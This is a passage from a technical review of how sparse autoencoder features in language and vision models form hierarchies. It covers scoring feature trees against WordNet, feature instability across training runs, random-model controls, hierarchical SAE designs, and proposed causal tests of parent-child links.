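| Type of SAE | Features in graph | Links | Features on the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

Only the SAE with nested sparsity, which learns to reconstruct each image with several numbers of active features, produced a deep graph. WordNet's noun hierarchy can be a dozen levels deep, so most of these graphs are too shallow to reproduce its chains. The shallow graphs could still match it if the score accepted links that skip levels, such as "animal" directly above "dog".

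The SAE with a built-in hierarchy shows why good activation scores are not enough. It has 361 parents with 16 children each, and its design ensures that parents and children fire together consistently. But the parents were almost always more specific than their children, when they should be more general. One parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no clear connection to either. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the child features, many of which have no discernible meaning.

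They used ImageNet's hierarchy only to check their measures. They treated each class as if it were a perfect feature and found that the child was more specific than its parent in 94% of the links, and that siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. This shows that the measures respond to a real taxonomy, but the researchers did not test how many links in the SAE graphs are in WordNet.

A WordNet score and a similarity score could disagree about the "pool" family in CLIP. WordNet has separate synsets for different senses of "pool", so no single synset covers both swimming pools and billiards tables. Grandien and colleagues think CLIP places these images close together because they share the word. If so, a similarity score based on CLIP's own vectors could rate the family as coherent. *SAE++* (2026) also scores parents by the average similarity of their children, so its results would depend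 on how it measures similarity.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have compared links from language models with WordNet, but not links between SAE features. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's vectors to infer which concepts are kinds of others. It reached an F1 of 0.77 for animals in a Llama model and 0.76 for food in a Gemma model. All the concepts came from WordNet, so the researchers did not have to decide what a node meant or whether WordNet contained a matching concept. These scores suggest that if an SAE tree does badly, the choice of nodes may be a bigger problem than the links between them.

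*TaxoSAE* (2026) uses SAEs on a language model, but trains them to follow a given taxonomy. It tests them on two small taxonomies built from the general knowledge databases ConceptNet and Freebase, each with three levels and at most 18 categories at the bottom. Because the taxonomy is part of the training, the results can't show what tree an ordinary SAE would produce.

Peng and colleagues built a much larger graph, with 114,762 links between features of a text-embedding model. To exclude chance links, they required activation coverage to be at least five times the parent's overall firing rate. This graph would be a good candidate for scoring against WordNet, but they instead compared its features with hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, and listed 64 of the links as examples.

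### A tree with ten links

An invented example shows what a link-by-link score would measure. Suppose an SAE yields four small families of features, modelled on splits that researchers have found, in which every link has an activation coverage of at least 0.95. The last two columns show whether WordNet has a synset for both features and whether it places the child below the parent.

| Parent | Child | Both in WordNet? | Child below parent? |
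|---|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with L | Words beginning with lowercase l | No | |
| Words beginning with L | Words beginning with capital L | No | |
| Base64 | Letters in base64 | No | |
| Base64 | Digits in base64 | No | |
| Base64 | Encoded text in base64 | No | |
| "The" | "The" in mathematics | No | |
| "The" | "The" in physics | No | |
| Scientific disciplines | Biology | Yes | Yes |
| Scientific disciplines | Physics | Yes | Yes |
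| Scientific disciplines | The word "science" | Yes | No |

In WordNet, biology is a life science, a life science is a natural science, and a natural science is a science. Physics is directly under natural science. "Science" and "scientific discipline" belong to the same synset, so neither is a kind of the other.

Two of the ten links therefore match, which gives a precision of 0.2. But only three links are mappable, meaning that both features have a synset, and two of those three match. The two figures are related in a simple way:

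$$\frac{\text{matches}}{\text{all links}} = \frac{\text{mappable links}}{\text{all links}} \times \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{mappable links}} = \frac{3}{10} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{2}{10}$$

A low overall score can therefore mean that most features have no WordNet synset, that the links that can be checked don't match WordNet, or both. In this tree, the low score comes mostly from missing synsets. Even if every mappable link matched, precision would be only 0.3.

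The score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE:

| Choice | Share of all links | Share of mappable links |
|---|---|---|
| Accept indirect links | 2/10 | 2/3 |
| Accept only direct links | 0/10 | 0/3 |
| Accept indirect links and map the L features to the letter L | 2/10 | 2/5 |
| Accept indirect links and label the last parent "fields of study" | 3/10 | 3/3 |

If only direct links count, none of this tree's links match WordNet, because WordNet has intermediate categories that the tree lacks. A score could instead give partial credit based on distance. *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (2021) counts the steps between two synsets, going through their closest common ancestor if neither is above the other. By this count, physics is two steps from science and biology is three.

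Mapping the L features to the letter L adds two mappable links, but both fail because WordNet has a single synset for uppercase and lowercase L. WordNet lists science as a field of study, so the new label for the last parent makes every link from it match, even though the features and their activations haven't changed.

### Features without a synset

Seven of the ten links fail because at least one of their features has no synset. For the base64 family, the parent has no synset, and a letter in a base64 string is not a kind of encoded data anyway. For "the", neither the parent nor the child has one.

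Excluding links that can't be mapped to WordNet avoids penalizing the SAE for WordNet's limits, but the score then covers only part of the feature tree. An SAE could gain thousands of features for function words and encoded strings without changing its precision on mappable links. Researchers would also need to report the share of links that are mappable, because that is the figure non-semantic splits lower most directly.

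No one knows how low it would be for a real language model. Many features that follow a word's form, such as the one for "Manhattan" in GPT-2 Small, would still have a synset. A tree with many such leaves might be mostly mappable even though its features respond to spelling.

### Links of the wrong kind

Both features can have a synset and still be related in a way that a hypernym link doesn't express. In the example, "science" fails because it means the same as its parent. Other pairs fail because the two things are only associated. Grandien and colleagues count tennis as a valid parent for "tennis racket" because a racket is a specific aspect of the sport, but a racket is not a kind of tennis. Their chicken feature has roosters and hens below it, which are kinds of chicken, but also eggs, which are not.

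This problem may be very common in language models. At least 95% of the links in *Features have life history. And we should care* failed its test for taxonomic links. In the central part of the graph, parent and child shared on average less than half a token out of their top eight. The result hardly changed when the researchers ignored the 50 most common tokens, so words such as "the" don't explain it. But the test compares tokens, not meanings, so it could reject a good link, such as one between features for animals and dogs. The 95% therefore suggests that many links aren't taxonomic, but it doesn't estimate how many WordNet would reject.

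### Groups that cut across categories

One might avoid labels by mapping each feature to the lowest common hypernym of the words on which it fires, as Olson and colleagues did with image classes. This would give every feature for nouns a synset, so the links in the L family could be mapped, but they would fail. "Lamp", "lizard" and "liberty" share no WordNet hypernym below "entity", the top of the noun hierarchy. The features for lowercase and capital L would probably both map to "entity", as would their parent.

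Ontological coverage would also be very low, since words that begin with L are a small fraction of all nouns. The measure can't distinguish the L feature from one that fires on random nouns, even though the L feature follows an exact rule.

Groups based on meaning can also score low, so a low score doesn't prove that a split is non-semantic. Park and colleagues point out that the contrast between living in a house and living in water is neither above nor below the contrast between birds and mammals in the hierarchy. A feature for animals that live in houses might fire on cats, goldfish and parakeets, but their lowest common hypernym also covers many animals that live elsewhere.

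### Features with several parents

WordNet usually gives a noun one direct hypernym, so if a scoring rule accepts only direct links, a feature with several parents can normally match on at most one of them. For example, the "appellant" feature in Gemma 2 2B has three parents, which represent appeals, courts and parties to a lawsuit. Only the last could match, because an appellant is not a kind of appeal or court.

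The counts from Shen and colleagues show how much this could matter. Of the 7,091 features that had parents in their graph, 1,670 had more than one, so the graph had at least 8,761 links from parent to child. If WordNet confirmed exactly one parent for every feature, precision would be at most

$$\frac{7{,}091}{8{,}761} \approx 0.81$$

So even with perfect labels and a synset for every feature, features with more than one parent would lower the score in this graph by at least 19 percentage points. The loss would be smaller under a rule that accepts indirect links, because a feature's two parents could then be at different levels of the same chain.

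Limiting each feature to one parent would remove this penalty, but it could also discard the link that matches WordNet. For "the" in mathematics, the choice of parent would not matter because neither parent has a synset.

### Labels that don't fit

A feature needs a name before it can be looked up in WordNet. In one of the graphs from Grandien and colleagues, an automatic method gave the label "asheville", a city in North Carolina, to a feature that fires mainly on birds in flight against an open sky. A lookup would place this feature among cities, and every link to a feature for birds would fail. Even with a correct label, some of its links might fail, because its children also included plants and images of the moon.

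An accurate label can still fit more than one WordNet sense. A feature that fires on every "bank" could map to the lender or to the side of a river, but the features above and below it in the tree would match only one of these. Researchers who choose whichever sense scores best will overstate how well the tree agrees with WordNet, and those who always choose the most common sense will understate it for some features.

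Language models tend to label a feature by what its examples are about, so a feature for "the" in mathematical text might get the label "mathematics", which has a synset. Its link to a feature for "the" in physics text could then look like a mistake about how the two sciences are related, when it actually reflects a shared word. Bad labels can therefore hide non-semantic splits among the links that can be mapped to WordNet, and make the lack of synsets look less important than it is.

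### Errors in WordNet and missing links

WordNet isn't always a reliable standard for scoring. *Constructing Taxonomies from Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that WordNet lists arteriography (imaging of arteries) under arthrography (imaging of joints). A model that treated the two as siblings lost points. WordNet also places "good faith" under honesty, while the model placed it under sincerity. The researchers consulted several dictionaries and still couldn't decide which was right. Such cases affect only links that can be mapped to WordNet, so they wouldn't explain a low score for features such as base64.

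Precision also doesn't count the links a tree is missing. If the feature for female names doesn't fire on "Lily" because of absorption, the tree has no link between the two, and its precision doesn't fall. Precision could even rise if the missing links were ones that WordNet doesn't contain, such as a link between "words beginning with S" and "short". Recall, the share of WordNet's links that appear in the tree, would reflect some of these missing links. But it would have to be measured only over synsets that match a feature, since no SAE has a feature for every noun in WordNet.

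A direct test on a language model would therefore need to report the share of mappable links, precision on those links, recall, and a comparison with chance. To estimate chance, researchers could shuffle the children among the parents, much as *HiPACE* did with WordNet's families, and score the tree again. If a real tree scored 0.2 and its shuffled versions scored 0.01, the tree would reflect WordNet's categories considerably despite its low precision.

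## Whether these splits describe the model or the autoencoder

A feature tree could match WordNet poorly and still describe the model correctly. For that, three things must be true: the features can rebuild the model's activations, the model uses what they represent, and the links between parents and children correspond to something inside the model. SAE training rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so an SAE can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. The model can also use two features without one being a narrower version of the other.

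### How much of the model's performance the features recover

Bricken and colleagues tested reconstruction by putting the SAE's output into their one-layer model in place of the MLP's own activations. A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so worse predictions raise it. They compared this rise with the rise from setting the whole MLP to zero:

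$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

For example, if zeroing the MLP raised the loss from 3.0 to 4.0 and the SAE raised it only to 3.21, the SAE would have recovered 79%. A/1, the dictionary with three base64 features, actually recovered 79%, and A/5, which has 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues advise caution about these numbers. They expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further percentage point takes more features than the last. Some features may also mix unrelated things when they fire weakly. The percentage also depends on the baseline. Leask and colleagues report that an SAE with 768 features in GPT-2 Small recovered 91.5% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations, but 87.6% relative to replacing them with their average.

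A high percentage doesn't show whether any particular split helped. Leask and colleagues tested this more directly by adding features from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually reduced its error. One of these fires on "make sure", and the smaller SAE was especially inaccurate where that feature fired. Features with a close counterpart tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

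Removing the old counterparts reduced the error again, and fewer features were active on average. Larger dictionaries therefore improve reconstruction both by adding missing information and by replacing existing features with finer versions. This supports the claim that splits help reconstruct the activations, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the finer distinctions.

### Effects on the model's output

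Evidence that the model uses a feature has to come from what happens after the layer the SAE reads. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the main Arabic feature in a sample passage, the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop. They also fixed features at high values while the model generated text, and the text matched their interpretations.

In a broader test, Anthropic's Claude described each feature from the places where it fired, then used the description to judge whether the feature would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for single neurons and 50% for guessing. A feature's effect on the output therefore tends to match where it fires. But the 74% is an average over many kinds of feature, and the evidence for particular non-semantic splits still comes from individual cases, such as the base64 digit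 feature that suppresses digits. Ablating a feature that follows a single word form usually changes that word's logit only slightly.

Bricken and colleagues also matched each A/1 feature to the most similar feature in an SAE trained on their second model, which differed only in its random starting weights. The median correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They suggest that some features may match poorly because the two SAEs split the same material differently.

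The match shows that features aren't accidents of one training run, but both models learned from the same data with the same tokenizer. A feature that fired on every "the" would match perfectly between any two such models, even if neither used it. Bricken and colleagues partly address this by multiplying each feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next. Features with similar activations also tended to be similar on this measure, so they helped the two models predict the same tokens.

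### Features that change from run to run

Agreement can be poor even between SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the SAE's random starting weights between runs. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than those that keep the *k* strongest features. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful description of a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

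The features that fail to reappear are disproportionately about spelling and form. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different random start. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a feature direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features were close to one extreme or the other, so the researchers compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%:

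| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which a feature fires | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Automatic descriptions that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Automatic descriptions that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The descriptions of unstable features also referred more often to capitalization and punctuation. A language model given only the descriptions classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

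Unstable features also had less influence on the model. They fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. This is the best evidence that some non-semantic features depend more on the autoencoder than on the model.

This doesn't apply to all of the splits, since features for single words were among the stable ones. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed, so they weren't random noise. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost equally well on another.

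For example, suppose one SAE describes a four-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Another might use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets can describe every point in the space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so none of the features would reappear by the 0.7 rule. The model could therefore contain the information about form even if the way an SAE divides it into features is partly arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues did not follow features as they split, so the stability of a split such as the one between lowercase and capital L has not been measured.

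### What a model with random weights yields

Some features could come from regularities in text, without the model learning anything. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries in each of their model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. This SAE still had many single-token features, including ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. They concluded that training gives the model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

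In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe each sampled feature, then measured how well the description predicted where the feature fired. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored similarly. The scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits the earlier result for a one-layer model.

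In another comparison, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance. A network with random weights still turns the same token into similar activations, and that seems to be enough for an SAE to learn features that are easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also compared SAEs trained on real and randomised models, and found very little similarity in how their features relate to one another.

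The existence of a single-token feature is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. The random-model control gives less reason to doubt splits that have a distinctive effect on the output. A random model could easily yield a feature that fires on digits, because digit tokens have consistent vectors. But there is no reason to expect that feature to make another digit less likely afterwards, since that effect depends on trained weights.

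Some features may also have no meaning. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, criticise the usual methods for assuming that every feature has a semantic explanation. They work out a feature's role from the weights, without using the text on which it fires, and check the result with ablations. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they found that features were most involved in attention in the middle layers.

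### Why a next-token predictor separates such cases

There is a general reason to expect non-semantic distinctions in a language model. The model's loss depends only on the probabilities it gives to next tokens, so a distinction is useful if different tokens follow in the two cases. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of the next token in each case, and let *w* be the share of occasions on which the first case occurs. If the model can't tell the cases apart, the best it can do is predict the weighted average of *p* and *q*. This raises its average loss by

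$$H\big(wp + (1-w)q\big) - wH(p) - (1-w)H(q)$$

Here *H* is entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. Suppose that in base64 text, letter tokens and lone digits are equally common, and a digit follows 20% of letter tokens but never follows a lone digit. A model that treated the two kinds of token alike would give a digit a 10% probability after either. Its loss on predicting whether the next token is a digit would be about 0.075 higher than if it distinguished them, which means it would give the right answer a probability about 7% lower on average.

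This formula doesn't include the meaning of the tokens. If exactly the same words followed "car" and "automobile", the model would gain nothing by separating them. "The" has the same meaning in algebra as in machine learning, but different nouns follow it, so separating those uses reduces the loss. WordNet groups words by meaning, while training to reduce the loss tends to group cases with the same continuations. The two groupings often coincide, because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar text.

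This argument explains why a model might represent a distinction, but not why the distinction would have its own direction or feature. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which the same loss is lower for a neuron that mixes cases. Suppose a model has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and must handle four equally common cases, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly there and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, which may have nothing in common, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the average loss is only ln 2, about 0.69.

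Depending on the size of its dictionary, an SAE can separate two cases because their activations differ, even if the model's predictions for them are the same. Evidence that a split describes the model therefore has to include a difference in predictions, as it does for "the" in machine learning and in algebra.

### Basic features or composites

Researchers have two main explanations of what narrow features are. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the narrowest features are the basic ones and that a small SAE blends them. The other explanation is that the basic features are simpler and more general, and that the pressure for sparsity leads a large SAE to combine those that often occur together. A feature for "the" in mathematics would then combine a token feature and a context feature.

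Both views predict that related narrow features will have similar directions, either because the model places similar features close together or because the features share a component. The composite view also predicts that a few reusable parts can describe many narrow features. The second SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on feature directions, without any text or activations, tests this.

Its description of the feature for Albert Einstein included parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. An Android feature had parts for mobile phones and operating systems, but also one for Californian cities. To check such descriptions more systematically, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared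 with the 20% expected by chance.

The parts also resembled features in an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the closest feature direction from such an SAE and retrained only the encoder, the descriptions were almost as accurate. Combining features from a small SAE can therefore approximate features in a large one.

This result favours the composite view, but it doesn't rule out the alternative. Suppose that the narrow features really are basic and that those in one family have the directions

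$$d_i = \frac{c + r_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where *c* is the same for the whole family, each $r_i$ belongs to one feature, and all of them have length one and are at right angles. A second SAE with few features would learn *c* as a part, and a small ordinary SAE would learn something close to *c* as its blend. This one part would account for half of each direction's squared length, even if the model never used *c* alone. What makes each feature distinct could then lie in the variation that the parts found by Leask and colleagues left unexplained.

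Features such as the one for Einstein are harder to explain this way, because their parts come from several unrelated families. A single cluster of close directions would not need separate parts for electricity and capital E.

If the composite view is right, the feature for "the" in mathematics would not be a basic unit. Spelling would still be part of the description, since words that start with E or R are among the parts. The information about spelling would therefore come from the model, even though the autoencoder created the split.

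Each view may also be right about a different part of the model. Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, where the model can add a token direction to a context direction. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on MLP neurons, and a neuron may fire only when the token and the context occur together. In that case the model itself has computed the combination, and a feature for it would not be just a product of the sparsity penalty.

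### Trees learned during training

Even if both features in a pair are real, the link between them may not be. The usual rules are used to find links after training, when absorption may have hidden some parents. Several researchers have instead designed SAEs that learn parents and children together. These designs can show whether non-semantic children disappear when an SAE is built to represent a hierarchy. High activation scores don't establish that a link is real, because an SAE's design can guarantee them, as it did for one of the image SAEs that Grandien and colleagues tested.

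Cao and colleagues built Tree SAE, in which a child can fire only if its assigned parent fires. They also introduced a reconstruction condition to exclude accidental links. They train a probe to detect where the child fires, and use its direction $d_c^*$ as an estimate of the child's underlying direction. The score for a link is the smaller of two similarities:

$$S(p,c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\ d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

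A high reconstruction score requires both the parent's direction $d_p$ and the child's direction $d_c$ to help reconstruct the child's concept. Feature 1343, the time feature with the accidental political child, also had two children for more specific expressions of time. Those two scored high, while the political child scored much lower despite its perfect coverage.

The training loss encourages the same property. Suppose that the parent and child directions are at right angles, and let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be their similarities to the child's underlying direction. An ordinary SAE reduces only the error that remains after both have contributed, while Tree SAE also counts the error after the parent alone:

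$$\big(1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2\big) + \big(1 - S_p^2\big)$$

If only the child contributes, the first error is 0 and the second is 1. If the parent and child contribute equally, the first error is still 0 but the second falls to 0.5. Ordinary SAE training doesn't favour either arrangement, whereas Tree SAE training favours a parent that contributes.

Neither condition requires the parent to be related to the child in meaning. Another feature, 4002, fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", and Cao and colleagues interpret it as representing numerical prefixes. It matched the direction for "Monday" more closely than the time feature did, presumably because "Monday" begins with "Mon". The reconstruction condition alone would therefore have ranked a parent based on spelling above the time feature. Cao and colleagues use this example to argue that both conditions are necessary. But a feature for words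 beginning with M could meet both, since it should fire on every "Monday" and contribute to its direction.

In their comparison of four SAE designs, Tree SAE had the most parent-child links that passed a test based on this condition, though some of its links failed. The test measures how directions are arranged in the activations, not whether the model uses the parent when it processes the child.

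### Letting children stand in for their parents

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, trained four SAEs together, with 2,048 to 16,384 features, and called the result HSAE. Each feature can have one parent in the next smaller SAE. During training, a penalty applies if the parent's contribution differs from the total contribution of its children:

$$\Big\lVert f_p(x)\,d_p - \sum_{c} f_c(x)\,d_c \Big\rVert_2^2$$

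Training also replaces a small random share of parents with their children when it reconstructs the activations. The researchers update the parent-child links regularly and assign no parent to the 20% of features with the weakest match to any parent.

To measure the result, they predicted that a parent would fire whenever at least one of its children did. The Hamming distance counts how often this prediction is wrong, so lower is better. They compared HSAE with separately trained SAEs whose features they linked afterwards:

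| Model and layer | Hamming distance, HSAE | Hamming distance, separate SAEs | Activation coverage, HSAE | Activation coverage, separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 23.2 | 34.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 21.3 | 36.1 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 28.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Removing it raised the distance at layer 13 from 21.3 to 29.7, while removing the random replacements raised it by only 0.9. The penalty directly rewards agreement between parents and children, so the lower distance doesn't show that the model contains the same tree. HSAE reconstructed the activations about as well as the separate SAEs did, which shows that a tree can fit them with little loss of accuracy. The fit is still loose, since average coverage is below the common threshold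 of 0.9 everywhere, and in Qwen3 4B the parent doesn't fire about two-thirds of the time that its children do.

HSAE also reduced absorption of first letters in the larger dictionaries. Luo and colleagues report one minus the absorption score, which gives these scores for Gemma 2 2B at layer 13:

| Dictionary size | HSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 4,096 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
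| 8,192 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| 16,384 | 0.078 | 0.156 |

The trees look mostly semantic, but they contain divisions that would not appear in WordNet. A feature for science, technology and research has a child for scientific disciplines, which in turn has one child for names of disciplines, such as "biology", and another for words such as "science" and "scientists". In another tree, a feature for longer periods of time has one child for units such as "week" and another for adverbs, a grammatical category.

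Luo and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether pairs of features had a parent-child relationship, and it accepted more pairs from HSAE than from the separate SAEs. They told it that features may respond to words, parts of words or concepts, and that a child covers a subset of what its parent covers. A child feature for the word "science" could pass this test, so a higher score doesn't mean that the tree has fewer non-semantic links.

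### Building in a semantic hierarchy

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) made meaning an explicit goal. Their design follows the theory of Park and colleagues, in which "corgi" would be "dog" plus a separate component. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child per parent can fire at a time.

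The autoencoder was trained on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. Some results fit the theory well. For example, a feature for marriage has child features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, and it also fires on "Shaadi", a Hindi word for marriage.

Splits by language and spelling became less common with the new design. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token in each language. The difference would be 16 if two languages shared none of these features. Between English and French, it averaged 8.4 with the new design and 9.8 with an ordinary SAE. Absorption of first letters also fell. Because the language model stayed the same, these reductions suggest that the splits depend partly on the autoencoder.

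But non-semantic children still appeared. A feature for airports had one child for American airports, one for airport size and one for the token "airport". Another top-level feature responded to names that sound like "Pay" and had a child for the token "Pey". It fired on the name of Peyo, the cartoonist who created the Smurfs. An ordinary SAE represented the same name with features for words that end in "ey" and words that begin with "Pe".

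Muchane and colleagues built the hierarchy into the structure of the SAE, but they still trained it to reconstruct activations. A child feature for one common token can reduce the reconstruction error as much as a child feature for a kind of airport. The presence of token-specific children in the trained SAE suggests that the activations contain information about form, even under a broader semantic feature. To check whether token frequency alone produces such features, researchers could train the same SAE design on a model with shuffled weights. If the token "airport" still had its own child feature there but American airports did not, the two parent-child links would need different explanations.

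### Testing a link causally

A causal test would have to change the model's activations and check whether the output changes as the link implies. A simple first test with HSAE would be to replace a parent's contribution with that of its children while Gemma processes a text, then measure how much Gemma's predictions change. If they changed much less than with randomly chosen children that fire equally often and strongly, the parent and its children would be interchangeable for the model as well as for the SAE. This would not show that the parent represents what the children share.

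For that, one would have to change the shared part and the distinctive part separately. Suppose that "the" in machine learning and "the" in algebra are both children of a feature for "the" in technical writing. If both links are real, three interventions should have different effects:

| Intervention on "the" in machine learning | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the parent's direction | Technical nouns in general become less likely |
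| Remove only the child's distinctive part | "Dataset" and "classifier" become less likely, but other technical nouns change little |
| Replace the distinctive part with that of "the" in algebra | "Quotient" and "subgroup" become more likely in place of "dataset" and "classifier" |

The first intervention should have a similar effect on every child, while the effects of the others should depend on the child. Measuring both matters because a parent and a child direction can have the same effect on the general category. *HiPACE* reports this result for directions added to a model's activations. An accidental link should fail the test. For example, removing the direction for time should hardly affect what the model predicts after "Republican".

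Changing directions would be safer than switching off SAE features, because absorption may have stopped the parent feature from firing while its direction is still present. Chanin and colleagues did part of this when they removed the S direction from the feature for "short" before ablating that feature, but they did not test whether the direction has the same effect for other words that begin with S.

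The base64 features would be another good case because the expected result is specific. Replacing the digit feature's distinctive part with the letter feature's should make digits more likely and leave other base64 tokens almost unchanged.

A link could pass such a test and still not belong in a tree, because a tree allows each feature only one parent. The feature for "the" in mathematics could have two parents that pass. Removing the direction for "the" should weaken predictions of noun phrases, and removing the direction for mathematics should weaken predictions of mathematical terms.
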